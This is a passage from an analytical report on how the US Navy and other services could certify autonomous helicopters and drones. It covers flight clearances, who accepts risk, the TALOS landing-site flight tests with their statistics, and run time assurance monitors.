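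The whole clearance process takes roughly six to nine weeks for a drone that no NAVAIR programme manages, and NAVAIR doesn't start work until it receives the customer's money. The customer must supply a description of the intended flying, a technical data sheet, operating manuals and a questionnaire about loss of control, fail-safes and mid-air collisions.

### The limits and the reader

The Navy issues a temporary clearance, called an interim flight clearance, as a seven-paragraph naval message to the command that may use it. The message identifies the aircraft and its configuration, sets the operating limits, lists procedures and warnings, gives an expiry date and contacts, and ends with any other remarks.

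The limits reduce the risk, and the warnings, cautions and notes describe the risk that remains. NAVAIR says this information lets the operator decide on an appropriate course of action. Part of a clearance is therefore written for someone who can exercise judgment. A pilot who reads a caution about blowing dust will understand that it matters more at dusk or with an inexperienced crew. An engineer building a decision engine would have to turn the same caution into a rule or a sensor threshold, and so would make the judgment otherwise left to the pilot.

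A permanent flight clearance depends even more on someone reading it, because it consists of manuals. The main one, NATOPS, contains the aircraft's operating procedures, limits and training requirements. A companion volume covers weapons and mission systems. The airworthiness office controls all changes to NATOPS, according to NAVAIR's safety team. If an aircraft had no operator, nobody would train from the manual, and its contents would have to go into the software or into instructions for whoever sends the aircraft out.

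Interim clearances mostly serve flight testing, but they can also cover aircraft in regular service. NAVAIR issued one in December 2024 for the V-22, a tiltrotor that the Marine Corps had flown operationally since 2007. The fleet normally flies on permanent clearances, though, which autonomous functions have lacked. Costello and Xu, in *Using a run time assurance approach for certifying autonomy within naval aviation*, cite two precedents, both uncrewed refuelling demonstrations. NASA and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran one in 2006, and the other used the Navy's X-47B in 2015. Both flew under interim clearances tailored to the tests, with many precautions and a human in or on the loop. A squadron could hardly assemble a test team for every refuelling, and Costello and Adams note that such clearances are not meant for general fleet use.

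Under the 2016 manual, any software change could require a new or revised clearance, depending on what it affected. NAVAIR could issue a "green box" clearance that allowed changes without further approval, but generally only for tests of software that could not affect the aircraft's airworthiness. A decision engine that picks landing sites clearly can affect airworthiness. The office could approve several defined versions in advance, but that would not cover a network retrained a month later on data from recent landings.

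### What the signature leaves out

According to the 2016 manual, a flight clearance does not authorise anyone to operate the aircraft, nor does it authorise a crew or a test. It also does not guarantee that the aircraft or a modification will perform its intended function.

This makes the official's promise narrower than Costello and Xu describe, since they say the office certifies that a qualified pilot can safely complete the aircraft's mission. The official vouches only for safe flight, and others determine how well the equipment performs. This distinction works well for a radar, because a helicopter can still fly home safely if its radar misses targets.

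When a decision engine chooses landing sites, its intended function is to choose safely, and a bad choice can roll the helicopter over. A flight clearance official therefore can't clear the aircraft as safe without judging whether the engine chooses well, unless something else on the aircraft reliably prevents bad choices.

### Who assesses, who clears and who accepts

Costello and Xu have described the official's role in two ways. In their 2021 study, evidence allows the certification official to determine "the risk they will be accepting". In the later paper on refuelling, Costello and Xu write that the risk is accepted or rejected "at the appropriate level" before certification. Official policy supports the later version:

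| Step | Who takes it | What that person answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the risk | Technical area experts and the programme's safety engineers | Whether the evidence supports the rating |
| Accepting the risk | An acquisition official, more senior for higher risks | Exposing people and property to it |
| Issuing the clearance | The airworthiness office | Whether the aircraft is safe within its limits and the right official has accepted the risk |
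| Qualifying the pilot | The squadron's commanding officer | The pilot's judgment |
| Ordering the flight | The operational commander | Whether this mission justifies its risk |

The Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024), which applies to every service, defines an airworthiness assessment as an independent technical evaluation. An airworthiness authority must then issue an approval before flight, affirming that the aircraft is safe enough and that the appropriate authority has accepted the residual risk. In acquisition programmes, the policy assigns acceptance to the officials whom DoDI 5000.88 names for each level of risk, although a poorly punctuated sentence in the preceding paragraph could be read as allowing the airworthiness authority to accept the risk itself.

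Costello and Xu's earlier wording is still understandable, because the official is accountable for the quality of the review. That is a serious responsibility even though somebody else accepted the residual risk. If an aircraft crashes due to a flaw in the evidence, investigators will ask why the official released the clearance.

The Department of Defense requires the airworthiness organisation to be independent enough of acquisition programmes and operational pressure to assess aircraft objectively. Accepting the risk is a separate job because it means weighing possible deaths against the need for the aircraft. An engineer who did both might interpret the test results to fit the answer the fleet needed.

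Commanders take on more of the decision when there isn't enough engineering evidence. The 2016 manual distinguishes airworthiness, the aircraft's ability to complete a flight safely, from safety of flight, which also concerns harm to people and property. A drone with an unreliable engine might have poor airworthiness but still be safe enough to fly over an empty sea. In such a case, NAVAIR could state its doubts in the clearance and treat the decision to fly as an operational one. The Department of Defense policy also directs airworthiness authorities to give commanders a way to fly urgent missions, with practical precautions, when there is no time for a full assessment.

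### The Air Force and the Army

The Air Force divides the work similarly. At its test centre, the unit that wants an aircraft flown must first obtain a signed risk acceptance. An engineer with delegated authority then issues a military flight release. The USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness requires each approval to cite the risk acceptance, so the paperwork shows that the engineer and the person who accepted the risk made separate decisions.

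The Air Force also sends some approvals to more senior engineers. The test centre's director of engineering normally issues the release for a leased aircraft flying under military authority, but the decision generally goes to the service's technical airworthiness authority if the risk is serious or high. In September 2025 the Air Force Test Center (2025) allowed its chief engineers to issue releases for modifications that met every section of the military's airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C. A modification that failed any section still had to go to the director.

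That is a sensible way to save the director's time, but it could miss a decision engine. Costello and Adams found that the handbook covers software and vehicle control in general terms but does not specifically address autonomous systems. An engineer might find that an engine complied with every section because none of them required it to make good decisions.

The Army calls its approval an airworthiness release. The same Pentagon policy covers the Army, so its airworthiness authority also needs evidence that the appropriate official has accepted the risk.

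### Clearing an aircraft that may well crash

The Navy already approves uncrewed aircraft whose reliability it does not know. NAVAIR divides clearances for uncrewed aircraft into three categories:

- Category 1 aircraft meet standards similar to those for crewed aircraft and should suffer at most one loss in 100,000 flight hours. They may fly over any population.
- Category 2 aircraft meet tailored standards, with at most one loss in 10,000 hours, and may not fly over densely populated areas.
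- Category 3 aircraft have a higher or unknown loss rate, often because nobody designed them to accepted engineering standards. They may fly only over sparsely populated or empty areas, and not intentionally over people.

For Category 3, the engineers assume that the aircraft will crash and set limits to protect anyone nearby. The aircraft's owner or sponsor signs a letter acknowledging that it will probably lose the aircraft. According to NAVAIR, authorising a flight by one of these drones "constitutes the acceptance of operational risks", so in this category the commander who sends the drone out does accept risk.

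The imaginary H-60 of the previous section chose a dangerous spot once in every 500 landings. If it landed twice per flight hour, it would roll over about once in 250 hours and fall into Category 3. If a supervisor on the ground caught 99 of every 100 mistakes, the rate would fall to once in 25,000 hours, which is within the limit for Category 2 as long as losses from other causes didn't push the total rate over it.

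Category 3 would suit a trial on an empty range, if a sponsor were willing to lose a helicopter that costs tens of millions of dollars. It would be far less suitable for the missions that justify landing on unprepared ground, such as collecting a wounded marine. The helicopter would have to land beside people, and the usual Category 3 limits exist to keep it away from them.

### Why a decision engine is a hard case

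Costello and Xu predict that certification officials will be reluctant to accept the risks of autonomous aircraft because no human in or on the loop will have ultimate responsibility for what the aircraft does. Strictly speaking, these officials would not be the ones accepting the risk. There is still a serious argument that they are poorly placed to do even their own part of the work.

Flight clearance standards assume that a person is in or on the loop. The Pentagon's airworthiness policy requires every operator to hold a suitable military or civil qualification, and makes no provision for an aircraft without an operator. NAVAIR's 2016 manual defined an unmanned aircraft as "remotely piloted or autonomous", so a programme could have requested a clearance for one that flew itself, but the technical area experts would have had no agreed standard to apply. Costello and Xu add that NAVAIR normally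 tests all the conditions an aircraft might meet, which would take too long and cost too much for an autonomous system.

The experts also have the wrong kind of knowledge for judging a pilot's decisions. A structures engineer can predict what load will crack a rotor blade and test a few blades to confirm it, but that training is little help in deciding whether a helicopter should land beside a school to save a casualty's life. The Navy's people who can judge such a decision are in the squadrons and on the oral boards.

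Finally, an ordinary clearance relies on a pilot to handle situations nobody foresaw and to answer for the result. Without a pilot, the official's finding has to cover far more situations, and nobody is responsible for what happens in the ones it leaves out.

These officials already clear automatic functions that pilots trust with their lives, even though no pilot could correct a failure. The F/A-18E/F Super Hornet has no mechanical link between the control stick and the surfaces that steer it, so a pilot cannot fly it if all the flight control computers fail. The 2016 manual places flight control and engine control software in its most critical class, along with software for essential displays that have no immediate backup.

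This reply rebuts much of the argument about responsibility. If faulty flight control software crashes a Super Hornet into the sea, nobody holds the pilot responsible. Military aviation already tolerates some accidents that nobody on board could have prevented, if an official accepted the risk beforehand. The reply also weakens the objection about standards, because engineers had to develop standards for computerised flight controls too.

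It does not solve the problem of evidence. Engineers can specify what flight control software should do with a given stick movement at a given speed, and can recognise a wrong response. A decision engine can cause an accident by choosing the wrong field, even when every component works as designed. Engineers can't count its errors until someone defines an error, and experienced pilots would disagree about many fields. For flight clearance officials, having to accept a new kind of risk is therefore a smaller difficulty than being unable to tell the person accepting it how large it is.

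### The MQ-25 and collaborative combat aircraft

Two current programmes are bringing more automatic flying into service, both with people supervising. One is the MQ-25, Boeing's uncrewed tanker for aircraft carriers, which needs a NAVAIR flight clearance like any other naval aircraft. The Navy's clearance policy already covered uncrewed aircraft in 2004, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue, and the 2016 manual required a clearance even for low-speed taxiing if an operator controlled the aircraft on the ground. The Navy has created a specialty for warrant officers, called air vehicle pilots, who will operate the MQ-25, so an official who clears it can still assume that a qualified person is watching.

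The Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets intended to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics flew the first prototype in August 2025, and Anduril flew another that October. The Department of the Air Force (2025) had reissued its airworthiness policy in April and described the changes as clarifying the text, updating the format and reflecting the creation of the Space Force. It then revised its instruction on airworthiness procedures on 30 June. The Air Force Test Center gave the new procedures precedence over its own older ones.

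Pentagon policy requires both aircraft to have an airworthiness approval, formal acceptance of their residual risk, and qualified operators. Approving a supervised prototype for testing is a much smaller step than permanently approving an aircraft that nobody supervises. Officials had already granted test approvals of this kind for the 2006 and 2015 refuelling demonstrations.

### Who else could vouch for the software?

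One proposal is to license software much as authorities license pilots, granting it more freedom as the evidence improves. The US Air Force Research Laboratory funded a study of the idea, *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate et al., 2016). The Navy already qualifies small-drone operators in stages. The first level trains them to fly in good visibility below 1,200 feet, and higher levels qualify them for busier airspace and eventually all weather. A decision engine could likewise begin with supervised daylight landings on surveyed fields, then move on to unfamiliar ground and later to darkness.

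Costello and Xu list the topics that the study considered, including simulation, the effects of machine learning and mathematical proofs about software. Another was "normative oracle generation", which means finding a way to produce the correct answers for marking a test. An oral board judges answers from experience, but no board could mark 100,000 simulated landings. A simulator can mark some of them automatically, because its data include the location of hazards such as ditches. Those data don't show whether a good pilot would have accepted a slightly worse field to reach a casualty sooner.

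Licensing the software would have one advantage over licensing pilots. Every helicopter in the fleet could run the same version, so all of their landings would add to one record, whereas a pilot learns mostly from his or her own. But sharing one version would also make the licence harder to withdraw. A commanding officer can ground one unreliable pilot and fly with the others, but a dangerous flaw in the software would ground every aircraft that used it. After each update, someone would also have to decide how much of the old record still counted. Someone in the acquisition hierarchy would still have to sign for the risk, because issuing a licence does not mean accepting it, just as the office that grants a driving licence does not accept the risk of the next journey.

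The commanding officers who qualify pilots could also assess the software. Costello and Xu did something similar when they had four senior officers review their landing protocol. The clearance process could accommodate such opinions, because technical area experts already accept specialist opinion as evidence. Commanding officers could write the difficult scenarios, decide which answers were acceptable and explain why. They would not have to take responsibility for the software, which the officers Costello interviewed did not want to do.

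Their approval would need cautious interpretation, though, because the four officers judged a written protocol and did not watch software follow it over several years, as they would watch a pilot. They are also familiar with human errors, such as a tired pilot continuing towards a bad landing zone, but might never think of a neural network mistaking a pond for a car park.

A joint signature would combine the two kinds of expertise. The airworthiness office could sign for the aircraft, its sensors and any monitor that restrains the software, while a panel of experienced pilots could sign for the quality of the decisions. An acquisition official would then consider both opinions before accepting the risk. Category 3 clearances are already similar, since the airworthiness office sets the limits, the sponsor acknowledges the likely loss and the command responsible for the drone agrees to the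 request.

The danger is that each signatory will rely on the others, as happened with the Nimrod's safety case. The pilots might approve the decisions assuming that the sensors can detect a wire, while the engineers approve the sensors assuming that the pilots have ruled out fields with wires. Costello and Xu's four officers made their approval conditional on the protocol's assumptions. For a joint signature to be worth having, someone would need to make a named person responsible for each of those assumptions.

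## Can tests show that a decision engine judges as a pilot would?

Flight tests can show that a decision engine follows its rules, and they are good at revealing situations in which those rules lead to poor decisions. They provide much less evidence of how the engine will choose in untested situations, where a commanding officer trusts a pilot's judgment. *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, by Costello, Jewell and Xu, is the fullest public attempt to find such evidence in flight tests. It analyses 21 flights that a UH-1, a utility helicopter smaller than the H-60, made in 2017 and 2018 with software choosing where to land and a safety pilot aboard. Later autonomous helicopters do more, but officials would have the same trouble drawing conclusions from their flights.

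### From a checklist to a specification

Before anyone can mark a test, somebody has to write down the right answers. Costello and Xu did this for landing on unprepared ground, starting from the pilots' SWEEP checklist. They turned it into eight questions about a landing zone and gave each a limit for the H-60:

- Size: is there a circle 75 feet across to land in?
- Slope: is the ground within 5 degrees of level from nose to tail and 2 degrees from side to side?
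- Obstructions: is the circle free of anything that would hinder a safe landing?
- Wind: is there a headwind of 2 to 20 knots and a crosswind below 5 knots?
- Power: will the engines have 10 per cent in hand throughout the approach?
- Elevation: is the site below 3,000 feet?
- Way in: is there a usable route to a hover above the site?
- Escape route: is there a way back to the starting point from anywhere along that route?

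The engine answers eight yes-or-no questions, which have 256 possible combinations of answers, and it may land only if all eight are yes. It checks its fuel, picks a zone, answers the questions, plans a route, flies to a hover and descends, repeating the SWEEP checks all the way down. If an answer changes to no, it flies the escape route and looks for another zone. It repeats this until it lands or has to go home for fuel.

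Costello and Xu then wrote the rules in PVS, a theorem prover, or program that mechanically checks every step of a logical proof. It can confirm, for example, that the rules never accept a zone where the wind or the elevation is out of limits. They also tested the model on 11 imaginary landing zones. It accepted the one that met every condition and rejected the other ten, each of which failed a single condition. This approach appeals to a flight clearance official because it gives a firm statement of what the software will not do, when nobody could list everything it might do.

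Costello and Xu acknowledge that this does not formally verify any software. In their model, "the slope is adequate" is either true or false, but a real helicopter has to measure the slope. A theorem prover also cannot check whether a rule is sensible. Read literally, the wind limit requires at least 2 knots of headwind, which rules out landing on a still day. Yet Costello and Xu illustrate the protocol with an empty football field in calm wind, which they expect to pass easily. PVS could not have caught this error because the model contained no wind speeds.

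The four senior officers approved the protocol on condition that its assumptions held. The two most important assumptions are that the engine can tell a dangerous obstruction from a harmless one and that its sensors give it an adequate picture of its surroundings. The UH-1's software came from a different team and did not follow this protocol, so its flights could not test the protocol, but they did show how hard it is to satisfy these two assumptions.

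### The helicopter and its software

Aurora Flight Sciences, an American aircraft developer, built the decision engine, TALOS, for the Office of Naval Research as part of AACUS, a project that aimed to deliver supplies to Marines in the field. The Federal Aviation Administration let the helicopter fly as an experimental aircraft on condition that a qualified helicopter aircraft commander was always aboard. One test pilot filled that role on all 21 flights, watching the engine's choices and taking responsibility for safety.

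TALOS scanned the ground from about 200 feet with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and refined its map as the helicopter came closer. The map marked safe ground in green, objects in red, ground too near an object in orange, and steep or rough ground in blue or purple. TALOS worked out the wind by comparing the control inputs with the helicopter's track over the ground. It did not check elevation or power, so even in its best landings it covered only part of SWEEP.

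Aurora's contract called for generous margins. TALOS accepted slopes of up to 3 degrees, although the UH-1 can land on slopes of 6 degrees. It also had to keep its landing point about 20 metres from the nearest obstacle, even though the rotor reaches only a little over 7 metres. The resulting clear area is about three times what Costello and Xu allowed for the larger H-60. The contract required TALOS to detect an 18-inch equipment case, and the software treated anything 11 inches high as a large obstacle.

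### Six flights to a script

Military flight testing has two stages. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its contract, and operational testing checks whether ordinary users could carry out the mission with it. The UH-1 flights had not been organised this way. Costello and colleagues sorted them afterwards and chose their own pass marks, including a minimum of 25 landings without a safety problem in developmental testing.

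The first six flights were at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia, between 11 December 2017 and 24 January 2018. The test team put equipment cases in known positions to see whether TALOS would avoid them. Someone also drove a golf cart into the landing zone during the approach to see whether TALOS would detect an intruder, and it broke off and flew its escape route. All 33 landings met the contract's requirements. Costello and colleagues recorded no safety problem in any of them and judged that TALOS would have passed.

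Costello and colleagues also noticed that TALOS stopped looking as soon as it found a spot that satisfied its rules. On the first flight it chose one spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground, and the safety pilot took over both times. On the second flight, the pilot took over to land nearer some senior Marine officers who were waiting to see the helicopter, about whom TALOS had no information. Costello and colleagues recommend adding a cost function, a formula that scores the acceptable spots so that the software can choose the best one. It would keep the helicopter away from roads if the formula took roads into account.

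### Fifteen flights with the Marines

In April and May 2018 the helicopter flew 15 times at Twentynine Palms, a Marine Corps base in the California desert. The first five flights were preparation, and the other ten supported a large exercise. Marines chose the landing zones, and nobody had cleared the brush from them. Costello and colleagues report 46 autonomous landings, although their table of flights adds up to 47.

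For these flights, the safety pilot's opinion replaced the contract as the standard. On 13 of the 15 flights, the pilot agreed with TALOS's assessment of the size, slope and obstructions of its landing zones and with its choice of landing spots. On 8 May, TALOS completed its first resupply of Marines in the field without help. The engineers had worried that the lidar would mistake blowing dust for something solid. On a later flight, however, TALOS landed normally in dust so thick that the safety pilot considered it a full brownout, in which the crew lose sight of the ground.

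TALOS's failures came from treating every object of a certain size alike. On the first desert flight, it found only two of four landing zones acceptable, although the safety pilot thought the UH-1 could have landed with good judgment and close crew teamwork. On 14 May, Marines marked a landing point on a dirt runway with sandbags, as their procedures required. TALOS classified the sandbags as obstacles and chose another spot, so the pilot took over and landed at the markers to refuel. On another flight, Marines who needed water had picked a place with a lot of foliage. TALOS could not find a spot that met its rules, and the pilot landed manually. A qualified pilot would have ignored much of the vegetation, knowing that air from the rotor blows tumbleweed and small shrubs out of the way.

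Costello and colleagues showed the results to senior naval officers who qualify helicopter aircraft commanders. The officers all agreed that TALOS, as tested, was not capable of making decisions reserved for qualified pilots. Costello and colleagues concluded that it was unsuitable for the mission and that NAVAIR would not clear it. Their finding is more credible because Jewell, one of the three co-authors, worked for Aurora as a test pilot and had an obvious interest in a more favorable one. However, the system they tested was a demonstrator that Aurora had never meant for service.

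Officers with the same authority had approved the written protocol, and the assumption about obstructions explains much of the difference. The protocol assumed that the engine could tell a shrub from a boulder, but it could not do so in the desert.

The verdict is stronger evidence about usefulness than about safety. Most of the desert failures were refusals of good sites, and Costello and colleagues say that none of the decisions there would have been unsafe. But they take a flight clearance to certify that a system can complete its mission as well as fly safely, so a safe engine that refuses too many good sites can still fail to earn one. Refusals are a serious problem when Marines are short of water or the helicopter is short of fuel. Smaller margins would make more sites usable, but the helicopter would pass closer to anything the lidar had missed. Avoiding this trade-off requires software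 that can recognise what its sensors detect, and Costello and colleagues suggest better sensors and a set of training images to help it do so.

Each of these failures looks easy to fix once someone has seen it. A programmer could make TALOS account for sandbags, and a cost function could include roads. The officers' doubts concern situations that nobody has seen yet. A test programme could address those doubts by recording how often new kinds of failure appear. An official would have some reason to think that few remained undiscovered if the last thousand landings had produced none, but fifteen desert flights produced several.

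### Two encounters with trees

In his dissertation, Costello describes two more serious incidents, both on the Quantico flights, which count as free of safety problems in the analysis of landings. On 12 December 2017, TALOS took off from a simulated base, misjudged the height of some trees and flew towards them until the safety pilot took over. On 23 January 2018, its planned route after take-off went through some trees. Costello writes that this "would have led to a mishap" without the pilot.

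The lidar had detected the trees quickly, but TALOS needed several seconds to add them to its map and plan a route around them. The delay mattered most when the helicopter turned in the hover and set off in a direction the lidar had not yet scanned. Aurora made TALOS wait longer before departing, and the problem did not recur.

The test team scored such events on a scale that the Navy uses for automatic landings on aircraft carriers, where certification requires a 3 or lower. The two incidents scored 5 and 6. Costello leaves them out of the landing results because they happened on departure. That fits the narrow task he set out to study, but an official who accepted the risk of an uncrewed resupply helicopter would also accept the risk of its take-offs.

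### What 79 landings can establish

The two sets of flights together make 79 landings without an accident. To see how much this proves, suppose that every landing has the same chance *p* of an accident and that no landing affects another. The chance of completing *n* landings without an accident is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

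(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. For 79 landings the bound is 3/79, or about 3.8 per cent, and the missing 47th desert landing makes almost no difference to it. TALOS may have been much safer, but its record cannot rule out an accident rate of one in 26 landings.

Programmes usually need to show something far better. On the Pentagon's risk matrix, a catastrophic hazard drops from high to serious when its probability falls below one in 1,000. To bring the upper bound down to that level, a programme needs about 3,000 landings without an accident. The UH-1 averaged fewer than four landings a flight, so it would have needed about 800 flights. A single accident would raise the requirement to about 4,700 landings. For a bound of one in a million, the next threshold for a catastrophic hazard, the programme would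 need three million landings without an accident, which no test budget could cover.

Even 3.8 per cent is optimistic, because the calculation treats all the landings as samples of the same task. The test team had arranged the 33 landings at Quantico to suit the contract. The 46 in the desert alone give a bound of 6.5 per cent, and they are little evidence of how the system would land among city buildings or in a forest clearing. Repeated landings in similar places also provide less information than the same number in different places.

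Simulation can supply far more landings than flying can. It helps most with failures caused by conditions that engineers already know how to simulate, such as gusts or a steep slope. A simulator would have revealed the problem with sandbags only if someone had thought to include them.

### Why a safety pilot weakens the evidence

The 79 landings are the ones that TALOS completed. An approach did not count towards the total if the safety pilot took over, which tended to happen in the difficult cases, so the total underrepresents those cases.

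The absence of accidents therefore reflects the performance of TALOS and the pilot together. An official deciding whether to remove the pilot needs to know what TALOS would have done alone. If both encounters with trees had ended in a crash, and assuming the helicopter took off about as often as it landed, there would have been two accidents in 79 cycles. The best estimate of the accident rate would then rise from zero to about 2.5 per cent, and the upper bound would be nearly 8 per cent.

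Counting every intervention as an accident would overstate the engine's failures, because safety pilots are supposed to act before they are sure that something is wrong, and some of these takeovers had nothing to do with danger. Engineers can assess these cases better by feeding the recorded sensor data into a simulator and letting the engine continue from the moment the pilot stepped in. The result depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces the helicopter, but this method at least restores the hardest cases to the test record.

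The pilot's presence also affects which conditions the team is willing to test. A crew that doubts it could recover will not fly into a confined space in a bad wind to test the software. The tests therefore tend to leave out the conditions in which the absence of a pilot would matter most.

### When the sensors get worse

Giving TALOS a few more seconds to process its data had fixed the problem with the trees. Costello took this to suggest that an autonomous aircraft's perception of its surroundings depends measurably on the quality of its sensor data, and that below some level the aircraft should stop relying on that perception. He looked for that level in a simulation of a task other than landing.

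In the simulation, an unarmed surveillance drone watches a hostile aircraft approach from 60 nautical miles away. The drone must pull back when the aircraft is 20 miles away and flee at 10. Troops on the ground lose its support if it leaves too early, and it may be shot down if it leaves too late. It tracks the aircraft by combining a radar with an infrared sensor, each of which measures direction, elevation and distance with some error. Costello set each of the six errors to 3, 5 or 7 (degrees for the angles, nautical miles for the distances) and ran all 729 combinations. For each run, he recorded how far the drone's estimate of the aircraft's position was from its true position.

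Costello then fitted an equation that predicts this distance from the six errors and accounted for about 82 per cent of the variation. On 25 fresh runs, its predictions were wrong by an average of 6 per cent at 20 miles and 9 per cent at 10 miles, and by 30 per cent at worst. Four senior naval officers judged that the drone could make a sound decision if its estimate was within 800 metres at 20 miles and 400 metres at 10 miles. Costello reduced these limits to 727 and 363 metres to allow for errors in the equation's predictions.

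If all six sensor errors are 5, for example, the equation predicts a position error of about 582 metres at 20 miles and 443 metres at 10 miles. The error at 20 miles is small enough to rely on the drone to pull back, but the error at 10 miles is too large to rely on it to decide when to flee.

Engineers can program this, and officials can check it. Pilots learn to question their own understanding of what is happening around them, and the equation expresses a small part of that habit as a number. The same approach could presumably detect when dust had made a helicopter's map too poor for landing.

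The experiment supports the general method better than the particular equation. Costello simulated one encounter, with the intruder flying straight at the drone at a constant speed. To make the results repeatable, the simulator used the same random draws in each run, so the 729 runs varied the size of the errors but hardly varied the draws themselves. This may be why the equation implies that a less accurate radar distance slightly improves the drone's estimate, which would be a strange result to rely on. A more serious problem is that the equation needs the six error levels as inputs. Costello had set them himself, but a drone with a failing sensor may lack that information.

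### Helicopters since 2018

Several companies have since flown helicopters that do more than TALOS did. Sikorsky, a Lockheed Martin subsidiary, has fitted its MATRIX autonomy system to Black Hawks, the Army's version of the H-60. Lockheed Martin's *US Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025) describes an exercise in Michigan that August, in which a National Guard sergeant who was not a pilot commanded a Black Hawk from a tablet after less than an hour's training. AVweb's *U.S. Soldier First to Command Autonomous Black Hawk* reports that the helicopter carried cargo 70 nautical miles and took part in a simulated patient transfer at an unimproved landing site. An hour's training does not teach someone to judge a landing zone as a qualified pilot would, so on a mission flown this way, the software or whoever planned the mission has to supply that judgment.

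In March 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced that the Army had received an experimental Black Hawk with the same system (*H-60Mx Black Hawk with MATRIX Delivered to US Army*, 2026). Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Completes Integration of MATRIX Autonomy Suite* (2026) says that the system can detect landing zones and avoid obstacles in poor visibility, and that the Army will use the aircraft to evaluate autonomy.

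Other developers were flying similar demonstrations by the autumn. Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026) covers the seventh round of flight tests of an uncrewed UH-72, which people controlled from widely separated locations. Ryan's *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (2026) reports that a Black Hawk with software from Near Earth Autonomy landed by itself, followed the terrain and accepted mission changes sent remotely during flights in Tennessee.

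A demonstration in Alabama came closest to the task TALOS failed. Δημητρίου (2026) reports in *Στις ΗΠΑ το Black Hawk RUC-60 άλλαξε πορεία εν πτήσει* that, during a two-hour event, a ground station changed a Black Hawk's destination in flight, and the helicopter planned a new route, checked the ground for itself and landed in a field. The work is part of an Army effort to convert existing Black Hawks to fly with or without pilots, according to Sampson (2026) in *Autonomous Black Hawk navigates, lands without assistance*.

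Current software may therefore perform better than the failures of 2018 suggest. But a demonstration is designed to show that a helicopter can do something, while an official needs to know how often it does it badly. That requires a count of approaches, refusals and takeovers, with the conditions for each. Defence Leaders' *Sikorsky Hands Over MATRIX-Equipped UH-60MX Black Hawk to U.S. Army* says that Army and company pilots had tested an earlier MATRIX Black Hawk over hundreds of flight hours. Even on the generous assumption that this meant 500 hours with two autonomous landings in each and no accidents or takeovers, the upper bound would be 3 in 1,000 landings. That is much lower than for TALOS, but still three times too high to bring a catastrophic hazard down to serious.

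Pilots' opinions could add something these totals leave out. Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating MATRIX Flight Autonomy to the U.S. Marine Corps* reports that military pilots at a demonstration for the Marine Corps flew a simulator with MATRIX as co-pilot and assessed its landings in confined spaces and brownouts. Such sessions could become a proper test of judgment if they included enough varied landing zones and used pilots the manufacturer did not choose.

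### Is a pilot the right standard?

Costello and colleagues argue that an autonomous aircraft must act much as a qualified pilot would in off-nominal conditions before anyone clears it. Existing approvals assume that such a pilot is present, so a replacement should do the same work. But naval pilots have had several fatal accidents on this task, and an engine that copied them exactly would repeat the decisions that led to those accidents.

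Officials could instead require that the engine crash no more often than pilots do. They would then need to know how often pilots crash per landing on unprepared ground, but Costello and Xu mention the accidents without saying how many landings the Navy made. The true rate is presumably far below one in 1,000. If it were, for example, one in 50,000, the engine would need about 150,000 accident-free landings to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse. A fleet might build up that record in service, but a test programme could not do so before the first clearance.

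Comparing decisions takes far fewer flights than waiting for accidents, because every landing zone gives a result. The desert flights compared the engine with only one safety pilot, which leaves it unclear whether a disagreement reflects bad software or one person's preference. A better trial would give the same recorded approaches to the engine and to a dozen qualified pilots, each answering separately. If the engine disagreed with the pilots no more than they disagreed with one another, it would be fair to say that it judged those zones as a pilot would. If the engine accepted none of 300 varied zones that every pilot had rejected, the same arithmetic would put its rate of such errors below 1 per cent.

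Such a trial should not penalize the engine for being better than a pilot, and a single score for resemblance to a pilot would hide where the engine is better and where it is worse. Slope is the hardest thing for a pilot to judge from the air, according to Costello and colleagues, and pilots often abandon a landing when the ground turns out steeper than it looked. A laser can measure slope. TALOS also landed in dust that would have blinded a crew, but it took seconds to react to trees that a pilot would have avoided almost at once.

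It makes more sense to set separate standards for the two kinds of mistake. An engine should accept dangerous sites less often than pilots do, since its errors could recur in every helicopter that runs the same software. It could be allowed to refuse more good sites than pilots do, as long as the commander had a crewed helicopter to send instead. By those standards, TALOS was closer to acceptable than the officers' unanimous verdict suggests, at least for landing supplies in open desert, though its departures needed more work.

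A decision engine can also agree with pilots by accident. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that certifiers sometimes need to know why a system acted as well as what it did. In their example, a car that breaks the speed limit might have the limit wrong, or it might be speeding up to avoid a crash. A decision engine could choose the same field as a pilot because the grass resembled its training images, then choose badly when the season changed.

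An engineer could point to the 11-inch rule and explain exactly why TALOS had rejected the sandbags. Software that learned from images would probably recognise the sandbags as markers, but its engineers would find it much harder to explain why it accepted or rejected a field.

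## Can strict limits on the software make the risk acceptable?

Strict limits can keep a decision engine from doing certain dangerous things, even if nobody can predict what else it will do. For a task with a measurable danger and a safe position to retreat to, that may be enough for an official to accept the risk. Limits help much less when the task is mainly judgment, such as choosing a field to land in.

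Proving an autonomous control system safe by traditional testing could take hundreds of billions of hours, according to Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*. Costello and Xu propose that officials certify what the system will not do, instead of everything it will do. A monitor would keep the system within set limits, called the clearance envelope. As long as the monitor works, officials can rule out behavior outside those limits without predicting exactly what the system will do within them. Costello and Xu hope the Navy would learn from these restricted operations, write proper standards and gradually widen the envelope until it matched what a qualified pilot may do.

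### How run time assurance works

Engineers call this design run time assurance, because it checks the software during the flight instead of relying on proof beforehand. The standards body ASTM International has published an industry standard for it, F3269. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe the design as they and others were revising the standard. It works in five steps:

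1. An input manager checks incoming data, for example by comparing sensors with one another, before the safety equipment uses them.
2. The complex function, which might be a neural network, produces a command. Nobody needs to have proved that the command will be right.
3. A safety monitor compares the state of the aircraft, or the command itself, with limits that engineers set in advance.
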